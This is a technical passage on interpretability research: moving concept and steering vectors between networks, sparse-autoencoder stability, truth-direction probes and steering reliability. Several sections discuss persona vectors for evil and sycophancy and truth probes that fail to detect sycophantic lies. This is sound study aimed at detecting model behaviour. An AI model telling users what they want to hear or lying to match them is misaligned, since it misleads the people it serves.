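Classifier weights change in the same way as gradients, and the sensitivity becomes

$$g' \cdot u' = g^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} u$$

This equals $g \cdot u$ for every gradient only if $W$ is orthogonal. The stripes example from the section on estimators shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one picture has the gradient (1, 1), and the second network is identical except that its first neuron's activations are ten times as large.

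| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Sensitivity to difference of means | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier's direction | (1, −0.8) | (0.1, −0.8) |
| Sensitivity to classifier's direction | 0.2 | −0.79 |

The classifier's sensitivity changes sign between two networks that give identical outputs. A penalized classifier, such as a support vector machine, doesn't follow the inverse-transpose rule exactly, because its penalty depends on the coordinates. The unpenalized classifier still detects the concept equally well in both networks, because $u' \cdot a'$ equals $u \cdot a$ plus a constant.

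Layers often differ in width, and then $W$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore fit a second map in the reverse direction. They use the forward map to move a difference of means, and the transpose of the reverse map to move a probe (a direction for detecting a concept).

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids fitting a map between networks by describing each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of anchor inputs. If two networks' representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, an input has the same similarities in both. Rescaling a single neuron would change the similarities, and they also depend on the choice of anchors.

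### Connecting image networks to text

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of alignment maps with concepts in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They used ImageNet pictures to fit linear maps between many image networks. To check a map, they ran the second network's classifier on the translated activations and compared its accuracy with its accuracy on that network's own activations. Translation worked well for many pairs, even when the networks differed in architecture and training.

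CLIP was the most useful target because it places pictures and texts in the same space. Once a network's activations have been translated into that space, they can be compared with a phrase such as "red food" without any example images of red food. This allowed networks trained only on ImageNet to classify pictures into categories they had not been trained on, occasionally more accurately than CLIP. On another dataset, similarity to text detected labelled attributes with an AUC of 0.8. Translation from CLIP to the other networks was less accurate, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to CLIP having fewer dimensions.

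If $c$ is CLIP's vector for the phrase, then

$$c \cdot (Wa + b) = (W^\top c) \cdot a + c \cdot b$$

so, apart from the scaling in the cosine, the method finds a probe $W^\top c$ in the original network. It shows that the network's activations contain information about red food. Using $W^\top c$ as a CAV would be riskier. Like a classifier's weights, it needn't point in the direction the activation moves when someone makes the food red.

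### Moving vectors between language models

Most recent work on transfer concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes vectors that change the language of a response and transfers them between two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), vectors computed in a small model steer a larger one. Its formula for the transferred vector is $Av + p$, where $p$ is the map's offset. By the derivation above, the offset should drop out, and keeping it adds the same extra component to every transferred vector.

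*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map between models to their unembedding vectors, the weights that turn a final activation into a score for each word. After this mapping, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also steered the 8-billion-parameter model, usually with effects similar to those in the original model. Because unembedding vectors are weights and steering vectors are displacements of activations, the same map is right for both only if it is close to a rotation.

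Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested directly whether a rotation is enough. For each word, they averaged over many texts how a small change at one layer affects the model's final layer. This gave the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors on some of the words and used it to move the vectors of words they had left out. They did this for 56 pairings of language models from different families, and also moved words into models that process images:

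| Receiving model | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, middle layer | Correlation with the own vector's side effects on other words | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Language model, late layer | Same | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures | Answers that name the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Images that show the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
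| Image classifiers trained without text | Rise in the class's score, relative to other classes | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |

The rotation had almost no effect when it was fitted to mismatched words. Where the best linear map did better than the rotation, the rotation still recovered 81–92% of what that map achieved, although it is far more constrained. Transferred vectors were much less effective than the receiving model's own vector. In the image classifiers they achieved only 23% of its effect, and about two thirds of the rise went equally to related classes, so a vector for one dog breed may mostly represent dogs in general.

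Murphy and Brostow also explain why angles within a language model aren't arbitrary. Most current models rescale each activation to a fixed length before a block processes it. A general linear change of coordinates would interfere with this step because it stretches some activations more than others. Rotations don't, so apart from an overall scale, they are the only linear changes the rest of the network can compensate for. This rules out the rescaled neuron from the table, but not a swap of neurons. The argument applies to one model at a time, so it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should differ by a rotation.

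These vectors are gradients of words, not CAVs computed from examples. Sadeghi and Becker transferred truthfulness and sentiment directions computed from labelled texts between three models of different families. They fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 texts unrelated to either concept. Depending on the pair, a transferred probe kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, while a transferred difference of means kept 44–93% of its steering effect. The probe did better in 11 of 12 cases.

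The maps were far from exact, which may be why this result differs from the derivation, in which a difference of means carries over exactly. They explained 48–70% of the variance of activations on neutral text and only 13–47% on the concept texts, so they probably lost part of the concept. Part of the gap also comes from the measure, because the target models' probes were already close to a perfect AUC, which compresses losses. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65–79% and did better in 9 of 12 cases. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

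They also tried moving each kind of vector by the other's rule, but each transferred well only by its own. If the fitted maps had been close to rotations, the two rules would have given nearly the same vector. A rotation may be good enough for word gradients, but an analyst moving a CAV should still use the rule that matches how it was computed.

Some pairs of models don't match well enough for their directions to be compared. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a linear map passes one model's late activations to another model's output layer at every word. Only well-matched pairs produced coherent text.

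### Can a flexible map create agreement?

If a general linear map between two layers of 512 neurons is fitted on 400 pictures, it will fit those pictures perfectly unless the first network's activation vectors for them are linearly dependent. This is true even if the second network's activations are shuffled so that each zebra is paired with a random object. A good fit is evidence that the layers correspond only if it holds on pictures not used to fit the map, and a map fitted to shuffled pairs does much worse on them.

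Similarity measures that don't fit a map can mislead in a similar way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated activations, and that this chance level rises with the number of neurons and falls with the number of inputs. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, particularly for deep networks. After they corrected for both effects by shuffling, most of the apparent convergence between large image and language models disappeared, but the models' nearest neighbours for each input still overlapped. This overlap doesn't show that a CAV in one model has a counterpart in another, because two networks can place the same pictures closest to a given zebra without sharing a direction for stripes.

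This objection is weaker against Murphy and Brostow, who used a corrected similarity score, fixed depths and shuffled controls. But one of their controls shows that much of the agreement between models comes from their trained word vectors, which pass through the network along its skip connections. Late layers of different language models had a similarity of 0.78, and it was still 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained blocks with random ones but kept each model's trained word vectors.

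Non-linear maps are much more likely than linear ones to produce false matches. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study maps from a network's activations to the variables of a hypothetical algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps matched language models with random weights, which can't do the task, to a task algorithm with 100% accuracy. Because such a map can produce the agreement itself, the agreement doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm.

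Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds linear maps that combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, the grammatical gender of a subject could be made to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

The comparison also depends on what the map is trained to do. Some researchers train it to make the combined network get the right final answer, rather than to reproduce the second network's activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that this can produce activations unlike any the second network normally has, and that a layer can even score as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Fitting the activations directly avoids that result, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model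 Stitching* (2025) objects that it can be too strict, because it also penalizes errors in directions that later layers ignore.

The safest way to compare CAVs across two networks is to fit the map on inputs chosen without regard to the concept, use it to transfer the CAV from the first network to the second, and compare the result with a CAV computed in the second network from the concept examples. The analyst should then repeat the comparison with a CAV for random pictures and with a second network that has random weights. If those controls match nearly as well, the original match isn't evidence that the networks share the concept. Someone who has the concept examples and only wants to know whether the effect survived retraining can skip the map and compare the two networks' sensitivities to the concept.

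### Dictionaries that change with the seed

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs where it has the largest weight. The autoencoder's starting weights are set by its own random seed. Changing that seed doesn't change the network being studied, so the old and new features lie in the same space and can be compared by cosine. Their order is arbitrary, so researchers first pair them to maximize the average cosine.

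Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match in the other dictionary, both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that rebuild the activation. Two seeds shared only 30% of their features with dictionaries of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% with dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had a clear interpretation, so a single dictionary probably misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

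Smaller dictionaries and longer training gave more overlap. The popular TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was less stable than an older type. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that, for a dictionary of only 15 features, an average of 93.3% matched across five seeds.

Features that contribute more to the rebuilt activations recur more often across training runs. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that the features contributing most were almost identical across five seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that nearly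 always reappeared accounted for most of the rebuilt activation and most of the effect on the model's predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. For example, in a four-dimensional region, one dictionary might use the four axes, while another uses four perpendicular vectors whose entries are all ½ or −½, such as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature counts as shared, although both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide up a shared region differently. They also pooled the features of several dictionaries and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. It was more stable than an ordinary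 dictionary and reconstructed activations about as well.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, stabilize the dictionary by tying it to the data. They cluster the activations into 32,000 groups and take the group averages $C$ as fixed reference points. Each feature must be a weighted average of these points plus a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad \text{rows of } W \text{ sum to } 1,\quad \|\Lambda\|^2 \le \delta$$

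On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features from different seeds rose from 0.54 for a TopK autoencoder to 0.93, and the dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well.

Some of this gain may come from the set-up. In the published code, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so if the runs share the same reference points, they also start from the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar effect in other work, where dictionaries for neighbouring layers may have matched partly because they all had the same seed. The archetypal features are also more similar to one another. About 17% of the dictionary's total squared length lies along a single direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK, so even unrelated features would have a higher cosine. Giving the TopK autoencoder the same fixed start would show how much the constraint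 contributes. The evidence that the features are useful is stronger, since on collages of known objects, a single archetypal feature could identify an object with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81–83% for TopK.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary for three image models at once. In each training step, an encoder turns one model's activation into a list of feature strengths $z$, and three decoders use that list to rebuild the activations of all three models for the same picture:

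$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \|A^{(j)} - z\,D^{(j)}\|$$

Feature 500 then has a direction in each model, so no one has to match features afterwards. On new pictures, the hundred or so most important features were active in all three models at once 50–80% of the time. The features that were most often active in all three also tended to contribute most to the rebuilt activations.

Training rewards the dictionary for features that work in every model, so it could be forcing together directions that the models don't share. As a check, Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained separately on each model. Only 23–38% of the universal features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, though none did in a random baseline. They interpret the rest as concepts that separate training misses. That may be right, but separately trained dictionaries also differ when only the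 seed changes, so a missing partner is weak evidence either way. A stronger control would add a fourth network with random weights and count how many features still seemed universal.

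## How stable are concept directions in language models?

Two directions from the same layer of one language model lie in the same vector space, so an analyst can compare them without an alignment map. Researchers have tested whether concept directions remain stable when the layer, prompt, topic or training stage changes. They check whether the old and new vectors have a high cosine similarity, whether a vector found on one dataset detects the concept in another, and whether adding the vector to the model's activations reliably changes what the model writes. These three tests often give conflicting results.

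### From contrasting prompts to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces one activation per token. Researchers often use the last token's activation to represent a whole text, because it can contain information from all earlier tokens. The concept and reference examples are usually pairs of prompts that differ in little besides the concept.

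Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common recipe. Each prompt is a question with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour of interest, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers append the letter of that answer and record the activation $a_i^+$ at the letter. They do the same with the other answer to get $a_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference over *n* questions:

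$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

This is a difference-of-means CAV with matched examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same question, so much of the question's influence cancels out. If the two activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, matching cuts the variance of the vector by 90% compared with using unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues also randomized which answer was "A", so that the vector would not simply represent the letter. To steer the model, they added a multiple of *v* to its activations as it answered.

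*From Stories to Features* (2026) extends this approach to 1,036 concepts, using paired stories about each concept and its opposite. More examples also made vectors more stable in a small language model, where the approximate 1/*N* law of Wenkmann and Garreau held.

### How far a direction turns between layers

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer doesn't replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, so the activation is a running sum, called the residual stream. If layer *l* adds $u_l$, then $a_{l+1} = a_l + u_l$, and the difference of means follows the same rule:

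$$v_{l+1} = v_l + (\bar u_l^{+} - \bar u_l^{-})$$

Each layer of a language model adds to the activations it receives, so the concept vector at one layer is still part of the vector at the next. If a layer adds the same amount on average to the concept texts and the comparison texts, the vector doesn't change. If $v_l$ is (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1) more on average to the concept texts, the vector turns by 45 degrees. The cosine between two layers' vectors therefore reflects what the layers in between have added. It does not have this meaning in an image network that replaces its activations at each layer. Even in a language model the comparison is not exact, because a layer can erase what an earlier one added, and later layers may use the same direction differently.

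A concept's vectors in neighbouring layers can have a cosine of about 0.9, but small turns add up. If each layer turned the vector by that much in a new direction, eleven layers would bring the cosine down to about 0.3. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found a drop of this size. He computed difference-of-means vectors for 17 concepts in 29 base models (language models not yet trained to be chat assistants). He divided each model's depth into segments, each around a layer where the concept's examples separate especially well. The vectors at the first and last layers of a segment had an average cosine of 0.285, an angle of 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have lowered the cosine only to 0.970.

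Concept directions turn unevenly across layers, and the largest turn at a single layer brought the cosine down to 0.62 on average. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also reports sharp turns at particular layers for vectors that represent character traits. The activations of ordinary text turned at other layers, so these sharp turns seem specific to the traits.

Later layers seem to be better places to take a vector in general, but the layer just after the vector stops turning has no special advantage. Henry first thought this layer was the best choice, and vectors from it did outperform those from the layer of greatest separation in 69% of cases. But they outperformed vectors from a similar depth in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance.

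### Persona vectors during training

The angle between concept directions is also fairly meaningful when they come from different checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training. Training continues from the weights of each checkpoint to produce the next, so neurons mostly keep their roles, unlike in a network retrained with a new seed.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of checkpoints. It covers persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To compute a vector, the researchers have the model respond to one prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it. A second model scores each response for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only the responses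 that pass both tests, average each group's activations over the generated tokens, and subtract one average from the other.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked how Alex would act. Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They may have existed earlier, but the method needs coherent responses, which the first checkpoints couldn't produce.

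The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. A push along an early vector has about 30% of its length along the final direction, which may be enough for a visible effect, and vectors from later checkpoints did steer more strongly. The findings mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that early vectors for evil had almost no effect on its chat version.

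A trait vector can work on kinds of text other than the one it was computed from. Vectors for evil computed from descriptions, dialogues or stories each raised the average evil score on all three kinds of text, by 4 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Only the smallest rise was not statistically significant, but individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points. The choice of model used to write the contrasting prompts also seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait vectors for Llama-3-8B still worked well when a much smaller model had written the prompts.

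A vector can keep changing after it has become useful. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two small Pythia models. Probes usually got steadily better at detecting a concept, but the training loss became especially sensitive to some concepts' directions several times, which suggests that the model may learn a concept in several stages. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) proposes, only as a rule of thumb, that sudden changes in the cosine between neighbouring checkpoints signal that steering will soon work.

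### Does a truth direction work on negated sentences?

Much of the research on detection concerns truth directions, which separate the activations of true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from those of false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes conflicting early results. Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing truth classifiers failed on negated sentences, while Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues then explained the failures by proposing two directions instead of one.

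To see how this works, let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that, apart from unrelated content, the activation is

$$a = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

The product τ*p* has a simple meaning in these sentences. It is 1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, whether the sentence asserts the link or denies it. Among affirmative sentences, true and false statements differ along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated ones, they differ along $t_G - t_P$. A difference of means computed from affirmative sentences separates negated ones by an amount proportional to

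$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, this is negative, and the probe labels true negated sentences as false.

Poulis and colleagues observed this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated sentences. An analyst who chose the first layer with near-perfect accuracy on affirmative sentences would have mistaken a direction for "these two things go together" for a truth direction.

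Probing a later layer doesn't solve the problem with negation in every model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested several models at two thirds of their depth. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements still separated true and false negated statements the wrong way round, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations respectively. Other probes correctly identified whether each negated statement was true, so the activations did contain the right information. But OLMo 2 made little use of it when answering, and Apertus tended to answer incorrectly. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 answered perfectly. These differences fit the suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe.

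The prompt also changes the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes they got for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those without the question, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that preceding sentences often change a probe's output even when they are irrelevant to the statement's truth.

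### Perpendicular directions can agree

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers from three sets of questions in five models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, which is weak evidence that the models have no common direction for correctness.

Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 along the first neuron and 1 along the second, and the two neurons are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores both depend almost entirely on the first neuron. The correlation between the scores is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, so the two probes would sort nearly all texts the same way.

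Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset ($w_A$) worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity between the probes. The close fit is partly built in, because the probe trained on the target dataset ($w_B$) is almost perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must also do well. Training $w_B$ also requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and an analyst who has those can test $w_A$ on them directly.

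Ying and colleagues used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these types generally worked on the others. They failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the opinion of a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, partly because the researchers labeled true statements as lies there, since the user expected false ones.

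Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as the separate probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on a mixture of tasks did much worse on a task left out of the mixture. These results are compatible, because a direction that works on several tasks included in training may not work on a new one.

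A linear probe trained jointly on several topics can succeed even if its direction doesn't represent anything the topics share. If a model represents truth in five topics along five perpendicular directions $e_1, \dots, e_5$, their sum separates true from false statements in all five. With equal noise in every direction, the separation along the sum is √5 times smaller than along each topic's own direction, but it can still be enough for high accuracy.

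### Does adding the vector change behaviour?

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured how the difference between the two answers' logits changed as they added more of the vector. The average effect was often in the intended direction, but for several behaviours the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the questions.

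The answer's letter or wording explained some of this. For some behaviours, the model was easier to steer when the desired answer was "A", and for others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed the vector. Balancing prevents the vector from representing a letter, but it can't make the model respond equally to both letters.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) repeated the test on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. This failure rate is closely related to the TCAV score because, for a small push, the change in the gap between the answers is that input's sensitivity score, with the gap in place of a class logit. If two thirds of the inputs move the right way, the TCAV score is about 0.67.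 An analyst of an image network might report such a score as evidence that a concept matters, but steering a model with the vector would give the wrong result for one input in three.

Steering can be unreliable even when the vector has little noise. For most behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. The reference included those 150 pairs, which inflates the cosine, but a value of 0.95 would still imply a cosine of roughly 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs.

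Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some included the answer, some an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some a few worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had average cosines of 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors still had similar average steering effects and mostly succeeded on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual inputs agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types.

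Vectors were most repeatable when the prompts contained an instruction but no answer. For most behaviours, 10 pairs of these prompts were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference vector, probably because every pair contained the same contrast between two instructions. But these vectors steered the model no more reliably than the others.

When all vectors came from the same type of prompt, the agreement between the individual differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ and their average was a better sign of how reliably steering would work. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which the effect was reversed. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

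A direction that detects a concept well may still steer a model poorly. Ying and colleagues isolated one general truth direction and 14 directions that each worked for a single dataset, then added them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it answered factual questions. The dataset-specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average. The general direction was the better detector across datasets, but it lowered this ratio by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because most of them came from factual data, while the general one partly reflected sycophancy.

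### A distribution instead of one vector

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, represent a concept by a distribution of vectors, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace. They studied 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and in Gemma-7B. The language model GPT-4o wrote 5,000 texts with each concept and 5,000 without it. The researchers drew 1,000 texts from each group, fitted a logistic regression and kept its weights as a vector. They repeated this 1,000 times with new draws, then described the 1,000 vectors by their average μ and the variance of each entry:

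$$v \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu,\ \text{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_d^2)\right)$$

The diagonal matrix keeps the calculation simple but ignores any correlation between entries. New vectors come from this distribution, usually within one standard deviation of the mean.

Zhao and colleagues compared the sampled vectors with the fitted ones. The fitted vectors had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, and the sampled vectors had cosines above 0.93. The sampled vectors classified texts about as accurately as the fitted ones, and sometimes more accurately. Vectors for concepts in the same category, such as two sports events, were generally more similar than vectors for concepts in different categories.

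The higher similarity of the sampled vectors isn't evidence that they represent the concept better, because cutting off a normal distribution at one standard deviation on either side of the mean leaves only 29% of its variance. If the fitted vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 and the cut-off applies to each entry, the sampled vectors should average about 0.95 for any concept.

The width of the distribution also depends on the number of texts per draw. If the variance is proportional to 1/*N*, 4,000 texts per group would give a distribution half as wide as 1,000 do. The distribution mainly measures the uncertainty of the estimate, although Zhao and colleagues suggest that it captures several facets of a concept. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, so the distribution also can't show whether texts from another source would give a different direction.

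To test steering, the researchers tried to turn angry film reviews from Llama-2-7B into joyful ones. They compared the average of many sampled vectors with a difference of means and with a single classifier trained on all the data. The table summarizes their results over nine steering strengths.

| Vector | Mean joyfulness | Highest joyfulness | Mean repetition and disorder (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
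| Difference of means | 1.33 | 1.80 | 5.07 |
| Single classifier | 2.01 | 3.02 | 5.22 |
| Average of samples within one standard deviation | 1.76 | 2.98 | 4.82 |

The sampled average gave slightly more fluent but less joyful text than the single classifier. This difference may be noise. Zhao and colleagues also averaged samples from within two, three, four and five standard deviations. If the samples lie evenly around μ, all five averages are nearly the same vector, yet at one strength the joyfulness of the text they produced ranged from 1.68 to 2.98. For steering, the method therefore improves little on one well-estimated vector. Its main benefit over a single vector is that it provides an error bar.

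### Which concepts hold up best?

Directions for the subject of a text, such as birds or sports events, are among the most repeatable, although researchers have mostly tested them on texts from a single source. Directions for simple facts are also repeatable when they come from a suitable layer. Among character traits, evil was steerable very early in OLMo-3's training, after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil is common and simple in online text, whereas humour requires language skills that the model was still acquiring.

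*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks how well difference vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences during training. The vectors separated the two early for irregular past participles but stayed close to chance for one form of subject-verb agreement.

Sycophantic lies are among the hardest to detect, and training a base model to be a chat assistant seems to make them harder to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

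How well steering works depends more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the average steering effects for each behaviour in Llama-2 and Qwen, although the models differ in design and training data. In Llama-2, vectors for accepting correction from humans worked comparatively well, while those for preferring an immediate reward had very different effects on two groups of questions. Behaviours that were easy to steer usually remained so when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama-2 and 0.69 in Qwen.

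Truth directions become less reliable when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUC of only 0.57 on the five-city sentences, while one trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation worked on new one-operation sums but much less well on sums with two or three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline.

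## What does a concept direction mean?

Suppose an analyst computes a CAV from red pictures, finds that it separates new red pictures from random ones with 95% accuracy, and gets a TCAV score of 0.9 for some class. The usual conclusion is that the network uses redness to recognize that class. It takes three steps to get there:

1. The direction separates pictures labelled "red" from other pictures.
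2. So the direction encodes "red".
3. So a high score shows that the network uses "red" for the class.

Testing on new pictures is enough to check the first step. The other two steps can fail even if the accuracy is perfect and every redraw gives the same vector.

### A high score for a colour that shouldn't matter

Nicolson and colleagues tested the second step with a simple form of Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. It has three colours, four shapes and three textures. They trained a network on each of three versions:

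- In version 1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In version 2, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- In version 3, every triangle is red and nothing else is.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in version 1 and a small positive similarity in version 2. In version 3, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

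The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In version 1, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high at several layers. In version 2, "red" also scored high. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red, and that the score was high because the "red" CAV was entangled with "triangle".

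A calculation with two neurons shows how this can happen. The first neuron gives the share of objects in an image that are triangles, and the second gives the share that are red. The concept images for "red" contain only red objects, in the shapes that red objects have in the dataset, so in version 2 they contain only red triangles. If all permitted combinations of shape and color are equally common, the difference-of-means CAVs are as follows.

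| Version | Average reference image | CAV for "red" | CAV for "triangle" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/4, 1/3) | (0, 2/3) | (3/4, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (1/3, 1/9) | (2/3, 8/9) | (2/3, 2/9) | 0.82 |
| 3 | (1/7, 1/7) | (6/7, 6/7) | (6/7, 6/7) | 1 |

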